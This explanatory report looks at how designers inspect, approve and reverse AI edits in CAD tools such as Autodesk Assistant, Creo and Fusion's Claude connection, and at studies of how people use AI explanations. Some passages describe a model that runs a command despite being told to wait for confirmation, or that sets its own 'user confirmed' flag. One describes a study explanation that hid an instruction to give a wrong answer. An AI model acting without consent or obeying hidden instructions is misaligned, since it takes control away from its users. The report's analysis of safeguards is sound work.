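Ten people took part. Two had designed gear trains and had more than ten years' experience with CAD in industry, and the other eight had three to ten years' experience of engineering design and CAD. Each person had ten minutes in each mode to find the cheapest wind turbine gear train that met all the requirements, which the researchers had deliberately made difficult. Half the participants started with each mode, so that practice wouldn't favour either.

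| Result | Explore | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Found a design that met every requirement | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Average confidence in the designs, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Easier to use | 7 | 3 |
| Taught them more about gear trains | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Would choose for daily work | 3 | 7 |

(The half points come from people who gave split answers, such as Copilot for experts and Explore for beginners.)

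The person who succeeded with Copilot had failed with Explore, so four people met the requirements in only one mode and six never did. If the modes were equally good, a split at least as uneven as three to one would happen more than half the time. Most people also finished only one or two designs in Copilot mode, because it took longer to learn. Ten minutes with Copilot is therefore weak evidence of how an engineer would do after a month.

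The difference in confidence wasn't statistically significant either. Ataei and colleagues appear to have used a test meant for two separate groups, even though the same ten people rated both modes. A paired test could give a significant result, but only if the two sets of ratings were very closely correlated (above about 0.9).

### Was the control real?

Five of the ten participants said they felt more in control with Copilot, though one of them described the feeling as "the illusion of more control". None of the planned interview questions were about control, and the study didn't measure it in any other way. Ataei and colleagues later write that a majority felt more in control, but five of ten is only half. The chart they cite covers ease of use, learning and preference for daily work, not control.

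People probably had some real control. They sometimes passed over the top recommendation because the part cost too much or would complicate the design. One participant said that the model covered only its own metrics, so the person had to think about everything else, such as internal stresses. Copilot let people apply that knowledge at each step, but one experienced gear designer had no confidence that the gears could carry the load, because the tool gave no load ratings.

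Other participants took the top recommendation. One said they didn't know much about gears and would trust the AI. Someone who does this at every step should end up with the same gear train GearFormer would have produced alone by always taking its most likely option, even though they made every choice themselves. The study could have begun to measure control by counting how often people departed from the top recommendation and checking whether this improved the design.

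Experience didn't always prevent this. One of the two experienced gear designers also kept choosing the top recommendation, until GearFormer gave every position the same percentage. He then became frustrated rather than relying on his own judgment, and said he was surprised that the tool didn't show him which position was best. Equal percentages meant that GearFormer recommended no position over the others, so this was when his experience would have been most useful. The percentages measure how strongly GearFormer recommends a position, given the requirements and the parts already in place. They don't account for what else the designer wants, so they aren't Horvitz's *p*.

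People using Explore could not control individual gears, but they could redirect the whole search in a few seconds by changing the target values. Nobody met the requirements with the first set of designs, and most people responded by changing the targets. One participant noticed that the designs kept overshooting in one direction, so they lowered that target and generated another set. Nobody changed the targets in Copilot mode, perhaps because there was too little time.

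A couple of participants suggested finding a promising gear train in Explore and then improving it in Copilot. Ataei and colleagues like the idea but haven't tested it. This combination would suit an engineer who doesn't care how the first draft is made but wants to choose the expensive gears personally. Several people also wanted to know why Copilot recommended a part, and the researchers propose adding short reasons, such as that a bevel gear can change the direction of the axis.

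## What lets a user inspect, refuse and reverse an AI edit in CAD?

An AI assistant asked to round the four upright corners of the steel plate to a 3 mm radius can round the wrong edges, use the wrong radius or put the fillet in the wrong place in the feature history. Each mistake is easiest to catch at a different moment, so this simple edit helps show what each control does.

The main example is Autodesk Assistant in Fusion. Autodesk (2026) expanded it on 16 March with a tech preview, an early version that may still change. Autodesk says the Assistant can now access "almost all Fusion functionality" through Fusion's API, the interface that lets other software operate the program.

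| Control | What it can catch on the plate | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the target | A fillet on a different part | A vague request about the right part |
| Seeing the plan | A radius of 0.3 mm instead of 3 mm | The commands may not match the plan |
| Previewing the result | Rounded rims on the bolt holes | It doesn't show what happens when the plate changes size |
| Accepting in part | One unwanted edge among four good ones | Later steps may need the rejected one |
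| Approving | An edit the designer never wanted | The designer may approve a mistake |
| Inspecting the feature history | Four separate fillets where one would do | It doesn't give the reason for the edit |
| Undoing | A mistake the designer notices at once | It can't recall a file that someone has already sent |
| Restoring a version | A mistake the designer notices days later | It also removes the good work done since |

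### Choosing the edges

The plate has 20 edges: four upright ones at the corners, eight straight ones around the top and bottom faces, and eight circular ones where the holes meet those faces. Autodesk's 2026 guide to the Assistant advises designers to select a face, an edge or a timeline feature before typing, or to name the target. One of its sample requests is for 3 mm fillets on "the appropriate edges", which leaves the choice of edges to the Assistant. Another is for every edge similar to a selected one. If the designer has selected an upright edge of the plate, "similar" could mean the other three upright edges or all the straight ones.

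The Assistant could ruin the part by filleting the wrong edges. For example, a 3 mm fillet around the rim of an 8 mm hole widens the opening to 14 mm at the surface, which leaves little or nothing for a bolt head to rest on. The guide suggests undoing a wrong edit, selecting a more specific surface and trying again. The new request should exclude circular edges and holes, and ask the Assistant to show its chosen edges before it runs the command.

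The selection helps the Assistant interpret the request, but the guide doesn't say Fusion enforces it as a limit. Nor does it say Fusion enforces written limits, such as the guide's suggested instruction not to change existing parameter values. The user's account sets a firmer limit, because Autodesk says the Assistant works with the access available to the user. That should keep it out of a project the designer can't open, but it doesn't protect the rest of the designer's own file.

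### Plan, preview and partial acceptance

The guide calls its recommended procedure "Ask → Confirm → Execute". For the fillet, it works like this:

1. The designer asks the Assistant to select the edges and describe the feature it will create, and adds, "Don't execute until I confirm."
2. The designer checks the edges, the units, and whether the Assistant plans to add a feature or change an existing one.
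3. The designer types an approval, and the Assistant runs the command.

The last check in step 2 is easy to skip. If one fillet feature already covered two of the plate's corners, changing its radius would alter both, even if the designer meant to alter only one.

The selected edges show where the fillet will go, but the guide doesn't describe a preview of the finished shape. Such a preview hardly matters for a 3 mm corner. It matters more when few people could picture the result from a list of steps, as in another of the guide's examples, where the Assistant creates a plane 30 mm from a face, splits the body along it and hollows out both halves to leave 2.5 mm walls.

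The guide offers no way to select only the steps or edges the designer wants. To refuse part of a plan, the designer has to describe the edit again and check the new plan. AutoConstrain is more convenient because the user can delete individual constraints from its result. Partial acceptance is also limited because some steps depend on others. In the three-step example, the designer could keep the split without the hollowing, but not without the plane.

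### Asking a model to wait

If a designer tells a language model "Don't execute until I confirm," the model may still generate a command instead of a plan, and the instruction can't stop Fusion from running it. A software gate can, because the program holds the command until the designer clicks a button that the model can't press. The gate works even if the model misreads the instruction or loses track of it in a long conversation.

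If a model obeyed the instruction 99% of the time (an invented figure), the chance that it would act without consent at least once in 200 edits would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The designer also has to remember to type the instruction every time. Even the guide leaves out the confirm and execute steps in some of its later examples to save space.

A gate can ensure that somebody clicked, but not that they read the message first. The message also has to match the command. If the language model writes the message, the designer might approve a fillet on four edges and get one on twelve, so it would be safer for Fusion to generate the list of edges from the command itself.

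### What Autodesk says it confirms

Autodesk says its Assistant confirms some changes before applying them. *Autodesk Assistant Enters a New Era* (Krenisky, 17 March 2026) describes this step in a passage about projects, folders, invitations and roles, but its passages on modelling and machining mention no such step. An Autodesk article updated in July repeats the claim for projects and invitations. Neither article explains whether software enforces the confirmation or the Assistant simply asks in the chat.

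Autodesk's *2026 Release Notes* (2026) report that in October the Assistant gained the ability to remove or hide items in the bill of materials (the product's parts list) and to override quantities and estimated costs. The entry doesn't mention a confirmation step. A wrong quantity wouldn't show in any view of the geometry, and it can cost more than a wrong fillet if somebody orders parts from the list.

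Designers might also check Autodesk's transparency cards, which are fact sheets about its AI features. Each card has a "Human oversight" field. "Yes" means users can review, edit or approve outputs before a final action, while "No" means the feature applies outputs automatically without a required review. A tool that allows review but doesn't require it fits both definitions, and the guide describes such a tool for modelling. The Assistant built into Autodesk's products also has a single card, even though its abilities differ from product to product. A designer therefore couldn't learn from either answer whether Fusion will wait for their approval before applying a fillet.

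Autodesk is clearer about an agent that reads construction bids, saying the estimator reviews every value and confirms before anything is saved.

Autodesk's plans for InfoWater Pro, a program for modelling water networks, are looser. The Assistant can't edit data there yet. When it can, Autodesk says, it will make changes only when the user asks for them or confirms its suggestions. A request alone would therefore count as consent. This is reasonable for "add a 3 mm fillet to this edge", but "get this plate ready for machining" would permit many changes that the designer hadn't thought about.

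Autodesk says that customers remain responsible for "review, approval, and final decisions" and that there is no general setting for turning the Assistant off. An individual designer can ignore the chat panel, so the lack of a setting matters more to a company that doesn't want its staff using the Assistant on certain projects.

### Creo's gate on saving

Creo, a CAD program from PTC, disables Save and Save As after an AI edit until the designer accepts or reverts the changes. PTC's *Reviewing and Accepting AI-Driven Changes* explains that Creo starts a session when the designer requests an AI edit and tracks every AI-driven change in that session as one group. A bar at the top of the window lets the designer see a summary of the changes, accept them all, or revert the model to its earlier state.

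This gate lets the designer decide whether to keep an edit after the assistant has tried it. If the assistant rounds the rims of the bolt holes, the designer can probably see the damage on the model before deciding, which is easier than finding it in a written plan. Even if the assistant ignored an instruction to wait, it couldn't get its fillet into the saved file through the ordinary Save command.

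The drawback is that Accept and Revert apply to the whole group. If the assistant adds a good fillet, then a bad pocket, then a good row of holes, neither command can remove only the pocket. Creo's ordinary Undo also works for supported actions during the session, but the designer would have to undo the holes to reach the pocket. Blocking Save might also push people to accept too quickly when they're in a hurry to save something else. PTC's page doesn't explain what Revert does to changes the designer made by hand during the session.

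Some tools need fewer controls. Onshape's AI Advisor, as launched in April 2025, and Aura in SOLIDWORKS only answer questions, and command prediction in Siemens's Designcenter NX suggests commands that run only when the user clicks them. BricsCAD's Auto Parameterize adds constraints by itself, so inspecting the result afterwards matters more.

### Commands from outside assistants

A designer can also have an AI system edit a Fusion model without opening Autodesk Assistant. Autodesk's *Bringing Fusion onto Claude for Creative Work* (2026) announced on 28 April that Anthropic's Claude could connect to Fusion through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI system, and Autodesk has two for Fusion. The Fusion MCP server runs on the designer's computer and works on the live Fusion session. The Fusion Data MCP server runs remotely and handles administrative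 work, such as inviting collaborators and managing projects.

Adom's *Fusion*, documentation from a company that connects its own AI to the local server, lists four tools. One reads information about the model, one runs scripts and manages documents, one undoes and redoes changes, and one reads circuit-board designs. To round the plate's corners, Claude could look up the fillet command, write a short Python program, send it to the tool that runs scripts and take a screenshot of the result.

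Anthropic's *Autodesk Fusion* (2026) says that the user has to enable the server in Fusion's preferences. Autodesk's *How to Improve Your Fusion Workflow with the Claude Desktop Connector* (2026) adds that users can adjust permissions for individual tools. It recommends starting a new project with only screenshots and questions, and saving before running any script that changes the model. The connection also supports undo.

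If the user can block a tool, the block should hold whatever the language model generates. But permission covers the whole tool, so allowing it to run a script that rounds four edges also allows it to run one that deletes every component. The designer would have to read the Python to tell the two scripts apart.

According to Adom's documentation, to close a document with unsaved changes, an assistant must also send a parameter indicating that the user has confirmed. The assistant sets this parameter itself, and Adom describes no check that it asked the user first, so this may be no more secure than a typed instruction to wait.

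The checkbox in the preferences also can't keep out a program that already has permission to operate the screen. The server is off by default, and Adom found no API command for turning it on, so its software opens the preferences window and ticks the box. People who install Adom's software presumably want this.

In Autodesk's *Fusion Comes to Claude for Creative Work*, Idriss (2026) writes that the AI isn't "making changes on its own" and that Fusion's settings and permissions govern its access. Controlling what Claude can access is different from approving each edit. Krenisky (2026), in *Introducing the Fusion MCP*, describes multi-step changes by AI but does not mention approval or undo.

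Whether a user is asked to confirm an invitation may depend on which assistant sends it. *Introducing the Autodesk Fusion Data MCP Server* (Krenisky, 2026) gives the example of a single request that adds a colleague to a project as an editor and creates folders for hydraulic design. Both Autodesk Assistant and Claude Desktop can send that request through the Data MCP server. The post mentions no confirmation step. Autodesk has promised one for invitations made through its own Assistant, but that promise may not cover the same request from Claude Desktop.

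Adam's *Autodesk Fusion MCP, explained* (2026) cites hands-on tests in which Claude applied a fillet consistently across two dozen edges when given the radius, but got loosely described shapes wrong more often than not. Adam sells a competing CAD agent, so it has a reason to emphasize Claude's failures but not its success with fillets. The explainer doesn't describe how Adam's own agent asks for approval or reverses an edit.

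### Inspecting the new fillet

Once the Assistant has rounded the corners, the designer can check the result by calculating the expected change in volume. Each 3 mm corner removes (1 − π/4) × 3² × 6, or about 11.6 mm³, from the 6 mm plate, so the volume should fall by about 46 mm³ for all four. If the Assistant also rounded the top rims of the four holes, the volume would fall by about 273 mm³. The designer should measure the volume in Fusion before and after the edit, since a figure in the Assistant's message could be wrong.

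A user can't tell from the volume how the Assistant built the corners. The timeline might contain one fillet feature covering four edges or four features covering one edge each. The plate looks the same either way, but changing the radius to 5 mm later would take one edit in the first case and four in the second, unless the four features share a parameter.

The position in the timeline can matter even more. Take a hollow box with 2 mm walls, which a designer makes by applying Fusion's shell command to a solid block. If the fillet comes before the shell, the inside of the wall follows the rounded corner and the wall stays 2 mm thick. If the fillet comes afterwards, it cuts into the outside of the corner while the inside stays sharp. At the corner, the thinnest part of the wall is then

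*r* − √2(*r* − *t*) = 3 − √2(3 − 2) ≈ 1.6 mm

where *r* is the fillet's radius and *t* is the thickness of the wall. From outside, the two boxes look identical. If the walls were 0.8 mm thick, the result would be negative, meaning the fillet would cut right through the corner. Autodesk's *Use the Timeline* shows a similar error, in which a fillet after a shell loses the solid edge, and fixes it by dragging the fillet to before the shell.

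An assistant asked to round the corners of a finished box could easily make this mistake, because it would normally add the fillet at the end of the timeline. The plan "add a 3 mm fillet to four edges" describes both boxes, so the designer has to look at the order of the features.

According to Autodesk, the Assistant's panel keeps a history of past interactions, which could help a designer match a feature to the request that produced it. The Assistant can also write add-ins, small programs that extend Fusion. These stay in the user's library after the job is done, but they wouldn't appear in the plate's timeline.

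### Where undo stops

Undo works well for the fillet if the designer notices the mistake straight away, but less well for edits that affect something outside the model or that other work now depends on.

Undoing an edit in CAD does not change files that have already been exported. Claude can export a batch of components as STEP files, a format that most CAD programs can open. If the designer emails the plate's file to a supplier and then undoes the fillet, the supplier still has the file with the unwanted fillet and could make a hundred plates from it.

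Invitations are similar. The guide's examples include inviting someone to a folder as a viewer and giving a whole group the right to edit. The project's owner can withdraw that access later, but can't take back anything people have already read or copied. A confirmation step is more useful here than for a fillet, because Horvitz's rule favours asking first when a wrong action is hard to repair.

Machining setups lie somewhere in between. In Fusion, a setup defines how the raw material sits in the machine and groups the cutting operations that use that position. One of the guide's sample requests is "Delete all milling setups." The guide suggests Undo for wrong selections in modelling, but doesn't say whether Undo restores a deleted setup. If it doesn't, the designer may have to rebuild the setup or go back to an earlier version of the file.

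Another sample request is to delete every operation with "rough" in its name from a setup. A machinist would mean the roughing cuts, which remove most of the metal. But "through" also contains "rough", so deleting every literal match would also remove an operation called "Drill through holes". A user could catch this if the plan listed the operations by name, but not if it only repeated the request.

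For actions that users cannot undo, the transparency cards include a standard warning to review outputs carefully before applying them. This warning would be more useful in the chat just before such an action than on a web page, since few designers will look up a card in the middle of a job.

If the designer adds thirty features after the fillet and then discovers that it rounded the wrong edges, undo is a poor fix. It goes back one step at a time, so it would remove all thirty features first. A better option is to edit the fillet itself in the timeline, but later features may refer to faces or edges that the fillet created, and those features can fail when it changes.

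Later features can also go wrong silently. In *Option to Fix Timeline Steps That Are No Longer Needed*, a post on Autodesk's forum, changjun.z complains that steps depending on an unneeded step may show no warning or error, which makes them hard to find before deleting the unneeded one. This is one user's report, but it resembles the earlier case in which Fusion dropped a hole's broken constraint without a warning. After removing an old AI edit, the designer should check the later features even if the timeline shows no errors.

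### Finding the version from before the edit

If too much has happened since the mistake, the designer can restore an earlier version of the file, but CAD users often struggle to find the right one. For *Untangling the Timeline* (2026), Deng, Zhang and colleagues searched seven online forums for discussions of version control in CAD between April 2005 and July 2024. They found 424 threads and judged 170 relevant, including 66 from Autodesk's forum, 55 from Onshape's and 20 from the SOLIDWORKS forum. Two researchers sorted the threads by problem, and a thread could count towards more than one.

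| Problem | Threads, out of 170 |
|---|---|
| Finding the right version in a long history | 47 |
| Removing or hiding unwanted versions | 45 |
| Working out what changed between versions | 17 |
| Working on parallel versions and combining them | 10 |

People post on forums when something has gone wrong, so these counts can't show how often version control fails. The threads also end before Autodesk Assistant could edit models, and AI edits may make some of the problems worse.

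Fusion saves versions automatically and labels each with a number and the time unless somebody writes a description. One user complained that by about version 50, it hardly mattered which one you opened to go back. An AI assistant that makes many small edits could lengthen the list quickly, and the list might still include edits that the designer later undid. None of the programs let users flag versions as obsolete and hide them.

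Fusion lets users mark a version as a milestone, with its own name and a detailed description. Users could create one before a large AI edit and paste the request into the description. This would take less than a minute and preserve some of the context that an automatic version lacks.

Restoring an old version also discards any good work done since. If the bad fillet dates from Monday, going back to Monday's file could erase three days of later work. Programmers often solve this by merging, which combines the good changes from one version with another. Deng and colleagues found merging limited or absent in mainstream CAD, because the parts of a model depend so heavily on one another. The designer will often do better to keep the current file, correct the fillet by hand and use the old version for comparison. In Creo, even this requires a separately purchased file-management system, although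 Creo has a stricter gate on AI edits.

Several tools can compare versions visually. Fusion, Onshape and SOLIDWORKS all show geometric differences and list the changed parameters. Deng and colleagues describe three of the displays in detail:

| Tool | How it shows the difference |
|---|---|
| Onshape | Lays one version over the other and marks differences in red |
| SOLIDWORKS | Shows the versions side by side, with altered geometry in yellow and additions and deletions in red |
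| Thangs, a site for sharing 3D models | Lays one uploaded model over the other and marks differences in purple |

Any of these should reveal a rounded hole rim that the designer missed on a large assembly. They help less with an edit that doesn't change the shape, such as adding "equal" constraints to the plate's holes, although a list of changed operations might include the sketch.

Autodesk suggests asking Claude to compare the bounding boxes of two versions, which is a cruder check. A bounding box is the smallest rectangular block that a part fits inside. The plate's bounding box is 120 × 80 × 6 mm both before and after the Assistant rounds its corners, so this check would also miss the fillet.

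Visual comparison tools also don't show why something changed. One forum user pointed this out, noting that engineers traditionally record the reason in a formal change order. If a colleague opens the plate next year and finds 3 mm corners, the comparison will show when they appeared, but not whether a customer asked for them or the Assistant rounded them because somebody typed "the appropriate edges".

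## How much explanation do designers ask for, and how much do they use?

A colleague who finds unexplained 3 mm corners on the steel plate would probably say they want to know the reason. If the software offered one, they might not read it, and if they read it, they might still leave the corners alone. Research on explanations covers three separate things that people often confuse:

- what designers say they want, in interviews and questionnaires;
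- what they open or read, according to logs, reading times and eye tracking;
- what changes their decision, such as rejecting a constraint after seeing the reason for it.

Suppose 20 designers try an assistant that suggests making the plate's holes equal, with a "Why?" button beside the suggestion. Afterwards, 18 of them say reasons are important. The log shows that six pressed the button, and one of them changed her mind. Someone could report the demand for explanations as 90%, 30% or 5%, depending on which figure they used. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of research, separates self-reports from records of what people did, such as how long they spent on an explanation.

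There is a fair amount of evidence about what explanations designers say they want, but much less about what they read. Most of the evidence about reading comes from people who weren't designing anything.

### What designers say they want

For *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025), Shah, Hussein and colleagues interviewed ten engineers from regulated industries, including aerospace, cars and medical devices. These engineers turn written requirements into diagrams of a system's parts and how they interact. AI tools such as DiagramGPT can draft the diagrams in minutes but don't produce CAD geometry. Seven of the engineers still used such tools, and three had stopped.

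Nine of the ten interviewees reported a lack of transparency, and one called explainability the biggest barrier to adoption. Engineers in every industry said they had to check the diagrams by hand, which took some of them weeks. Shah and colleagues suggest improvements based on the interviews, including tracing each part of a diagram to its source and justifying the tool's choices.

Many of the complaints are about mistakes as much as explanations, though. One engineer's team found that a diagram left out interactions between a car's braking system and its central controller, which the tool hadn't flagged. A list of requirements the diagram didn't cover would have been more useful than a reason for each line, because the missing interactions had no line to explain. The researchers had also planned part of each interview around the problems of unexplained output, so it isn't surprising that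 nearly everyone mentioned some.

Graphic designers who have to use AI at work have asked for reasons too. Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, interviewed 12 designers at an online advertising company. The company's software gives each draft advertisement a score that predicts how well it will perform, but doesn't explain the score. Designers must keep revising a draft until it outscores the best advertisement already running in the project. They typically submit about nine designs a day, which leaves around 50 minutes for each.

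One designer called the lack of reasons "a huge stress". Another said they could only revise by trial and error, and a third wanted to know what made the rival advertisement strong. Ten of the 12 designers disliked spending time on small adjustments to get a winning score.

These designers mostly wanted help with a losing design. When a design won, the missing reason could even be convenient. The designer who found it so stressful also said that, if asked why they had chosen an image, they could answer that it had a winning score. Most of the researchers work for the company that developed the software, and the designers' operations manager chose the interviewees. That might have discouraged criticism, so the complaints are probably sincere.

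Before building the tool described in *CritiqueCrew* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the researchers interviewed 15 designers, product managers and engineers about reviewing designs for apps and websites. One designer said an AI tool would earn trust by justifying its recommendations. Another wanted it to show where the problem was and suggest a few workable fixes, and described the ideal AI as an adviser that didn't get in the way of her decisions. She wanted alternatives and the final say more than reasons.

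Chen and colleagues then built an assistant for Figma, a program for designing interfaces. It comments on a design from the viewpoints of a user-experience designer, a product manager and an engineer. Each comment includes a rationale and a suggested fix, which the designer can preview before applying. When 24 professional designers compared the assistant with SpecAI, an existing tool that lists problems, they rated their trust in the assistant at 3.76 out of 5 on average, against 2.89 for SpecAI. But the assistant differed from SpecAI in several ways, including the previews and the highlighting on the design, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the rationales contributed.

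A second study makes the ratings harder to interpret. Another 24 designers, working on different design files, rated their trust in the same full version of CritiqueCrew at only 2.93, about the same as SpecAI's score in the first study. They compared it with a version of CritiqueCrew that scored 2.71, in which one AI expert wrote all the comments. Still, a drop that large suggests that a trust rating may depend a good deal on who gives it and what else they have just tried.

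### What designers open and read

No published study appears to measure how often CAD users open an AI assistant's explanations or how long they spend reading them. This may be part of a wider lack of published user testing. *AI for Better UX in Computer-Aided Engineering* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin et al., 2025) reviewed academic papers and company material about AI in engineering simulation software. The papers often claimed benefits for users without publishing any tests of them, and the companies generally hadn't published tests either.

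The closest evidence from CAD is an older study of people looking for help. In *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create*, Gmeiner and colleagues (2023) watched 14 designers use AI tools that were new to them. Seven designed an engine bracket with Fusion's Generative Design, which produces shapes to suit the loads and limits the designer enters. The other seven used a research tool called SimuLearn to design a bicycle bottle holder from a material that changes shape when heated. All 14 thought aloud as they worked and could use help files, video tutorials and forums.

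The designers often didn't understand why the software had produced a shape, and couldn't tell whether bumps and twists were there for a reason or were glitches. Yet they sought help only occasionally, mainly about problems with the interface, and often guessed what a setting did. Only one of the seven brackets met both the strength and the shape requirements.

One of the guesses was about how Fusion handled a load applied to several bolt holes. The designers expected it to divide the load between the holes, but it put the full load on each one. If a designer meant to put a total of 12,000 newtons on three holes, Fusion would design the bracket for 36,000. One participant wondered aloud which it was doing, said they hoped it was splitting the load evenly, and carried on. Most of the others voiced similar doubts, but only a few found and corrected the mistake.

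Reading a help file isn't the same as reading an AI tool's reason for a particular suggestion, and Gmeiner and colleagues don't report how often each person looked for help. But in their sessions, designers said they were unsure about something and then didn't look it up. In a survey, these designers would have counted as wanting more explanation, like the gear-train participants who asked why Copilot recommended a part.

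In CritiqueCrew's second study, 24 designers could address questions to one of three AI experts. In the logs, 52% of these questions went to the user-experience designer, 32% to the product manager and 17% to the engineer. These percentages don't show how many questions the designers asked, how many designers asked any, or how many of the rationales they read.

### Evidence from other software

The most detailed evidence on how people read explanations comes from a task unrelated to design. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed 283 people's predictions of whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants looked at data such as grades and made a prediction. They then saw the AI system's suggestion and made a final prediction. One group got no explanation. The other groups saw highlighting,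 a bar chart or text showing which data had most influenced the suggestion.

People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. One explanation contained a deliberately hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation didn't follow the instruction.

Spillner and colleagues conclude that most people hadn't read the explanation in detail. That is probably right, but somebody could have read the instruction and reasonably declined to give an answer they knew was wrong. The test also came in the easiest of the 15 cases, where the AI system agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the system agreed with them as when it disagreed.

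If designers behave similarly, someone who already wants the plate's holes to be the same size will barely look at the assistant's reason for suggesting an "equal" constraint. They are more likely to read the reason if the assistant suggests making one hole larger than the rest.

Time on a page is a cruder measure. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports a median of 21.4 seconds without explanations and 22.7 seconds with them in a sample of 128 people. In a second sample of 63, explanations lengthened the median time in every scenario, by 80% to 158%. Both sets of times include entering ratings, so they don't separate time spent reading from time spent deciding on a score.

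Eye tracking can separate how much explanation people ask for from how much they use, and it also shows what they stop looking at. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 16 participants reviewed shift plans with AI advice. When the advice came with explanations, the plan's median share of their gaze fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. The researchers suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. It's also possible that people checked the plan less even though they still needed to. A text panel in a CAD program could likewise pull designers' eyes away from the drawing when they should be looking at it. CODA avoids this by animating the drawing itself.

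### When people open an explanation and can't follow it

In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026) tested a chatbot that recommends laptops and was designed to be transparent. Below the recommendations, a "Why this ranking?" button opened a chart and a written summary of how well each laptop matched the user's needs. Another click showed the exact penalties the ranking program had given each laptop.

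This explanation caused the most severe of the seven problems that researchers found with the chatbot. They rated it 3 on a scale where 4 is critical, and rated the others 2. Four of the seven people who tried the chatbot had trouble with the explanation. One couldn't see why a laptop had a price penalty of 34%, and another found the idea of penalties negative. The chatbot also penalized laptops for not meeting requirements it had inferred, which confused one person when a laptop dropped in the ranking over storage they had never asked for.

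Satisfaction stayed high and rose slightly from task to task, even though the explanation confused more than half of the participants. Six of the seven said they would use or try such a chatbot, most because it saved time or effort. Some people also liked having the ranking explained, at least in principle. A company that asked its customers only whether they were satisfied would have missed the confusion.

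Usage logs wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The instructions for the second task were to explore the explanation, so the logs would show everyone using it. For the same reason, the study can't show how many people would have pressed the button by choice. Three participants who were looking for the explanation opened the comparison window by mistake, and in an ordinary log they might appear not to have wanted an explanation.

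The lesson for CAD is mostly to word explanations in terms the designer can measure. Suppose an assistant ranks several ways to position the plate's holes and puts one near the bottom because of a "spacing penalty of 34%". The designer can't do much with that. A more useful explanation would be "At a width of 160 mm, these holes would be 130 mm apart, but the bolts are 90 mm apart".

### What changes a decision

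Spillner and colleagues also found that people switched to the AI system's answer 42.9% of the time when it differed from their first choice. Compared with no explanation, a text explanation multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 and a bar chart by about 4.9. Highlighting had no clear effect, although all three formats conveyed the same information.

If 30% of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises that to about 74%, or roughly two and a half times as many people, not 6.5 times as many. The estimate of 6.5 is imprecise, since the data are consistent with values from about 2 to 22.

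These results and the short reading times suggest that an explanation can change a decision, though not necessarily for the better, even when people don't read it closely. Spillner and colleagues wonder whether people respond partly to the presence of an explanation, much as they may trust a chatbot's answer because it cites sources they never open. If so, a designer might accept an "equal" constraint because there is a solid paragraph underneath it.

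Designers resolved more problems with CritiqueCrew than with SpecAI, averaging 9.58 and 7.96 of the roughly 16 planted in each design. In the second study, dividing the comments among three experts raised the average from 9.92 to 11.08. But neither study removed only the rationales, so we can't tell whether the reasons changed anyone's decision. Counting accepted suggestions could also miss some influence, since one designer ignored some of the conflicting advice but said the disagreement had prompted a new idea.

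The table sorts the main studies by what they measured.

| Study | What people said | What they opened or read | What changed their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Interviews with 10 engineers | Not measured | Not measured |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Interviews with 12 designers | Nothing to open | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | 15 interviews, then ratings from 48 designers | Which AI expert they questioned | Problems resolved, for the whole tool only |
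| Gmeiner and colleagues | 14 designers thinking aloud and in interviews | Use of help, observed without counts | Not measured |
| Schott and colleagues | Ratings and interviews, 7 people | Participants had to open it | Not measured |
| Spillner and colleagues | A questionnaire on trust | Time before the final choice, 283 people | Switches to the AI system's answer |

Only the last study measured both reading time and whether people changed their decisions, with and without explanations. Its participants were members of the public judging students' records.

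### Why low use is hard to interpret

Suppose a CAD company finds that designers open 10% of its assistant's explanations. This could have at least four causes, which call for different responses.

| Why designers don't open it | Example on the plate | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It's useless | "Holes like these are usually equal." | Give a reason that concerns this plate |
| It's hard to read | "Equality score 0.83, spacing penalty 34%" | Rewrite it in terms of the part |
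| The case is easy | The designer already meant the holes to be equal | Leave it alone |
| The geometry answers the question | The designer changes one diameter and watches the others | Make that check quicker |

In the last two cases, low use is a good sign. The designer has made an informed decision without spending time on text.

The overall percentage also doesn't show which explanations people opened. Suppose 10 of 100 suggestions are doubtful and the rest are obvious. Two designers each open 10 explanations, so both have an opening rate of 10%. One opens the explanations for the 10 doubtful suggestions, exactly where they are needed. The other chooses 10 at random and, on average, opens the explanation for only one doubtful suggestion.

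High use is just as ambiguous. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), people used a tool for assessing whether an algorithm was fair, and how often they hovered or clicked did not correlate with how well they understood it. The researchers point out that a curious person and a confused one may both hover over the same explanation.

Researchers could separate these cases in a CAD study by including easy and difficult suggestions and recording what designers did besides reading, such as measuring a hole or testing a new width. They could then ask the designers to explain each edit in their own words. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes a similar study. Participants said what an AI agent had done to a spreadsheet and why, then filled in a questionnaire, while the software logged their actions.

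### Novices and experts

Experienced designers seem more concerned than junior ones about having evidence they can check. For *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) held one workshop for 27 user-experience practitioners with at least six years' experience and another for 15 with less than three. Both groups used AI tools to redesign Netflix's mobile app. The senior group commonly complained about invented facts and unreliable answers, and one asked how anyone could verify an answer without sources. The juniors were more divided. The comparison is loose, partly because the juniors had an hour less for the design work.

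Beginners can want reasons too. At the advertising company, one of the people who wanted to know why their designs scored poorly had joined with no experience in the field. One of the most experienced designers there also wanted to know, and worried about not improving without an explanation.

Familiarity with AI may matter separately from skill at the job. In the study of student records, text explanations multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 for people with no experience of AI, and by about 1.8 for people with some (6.54 × 0.28). The newcomers switched almost as readily when the AI system was wrong as when it was right. Neither experience of AI nor knowledge of education significantly affected how long people took to make their final choice.

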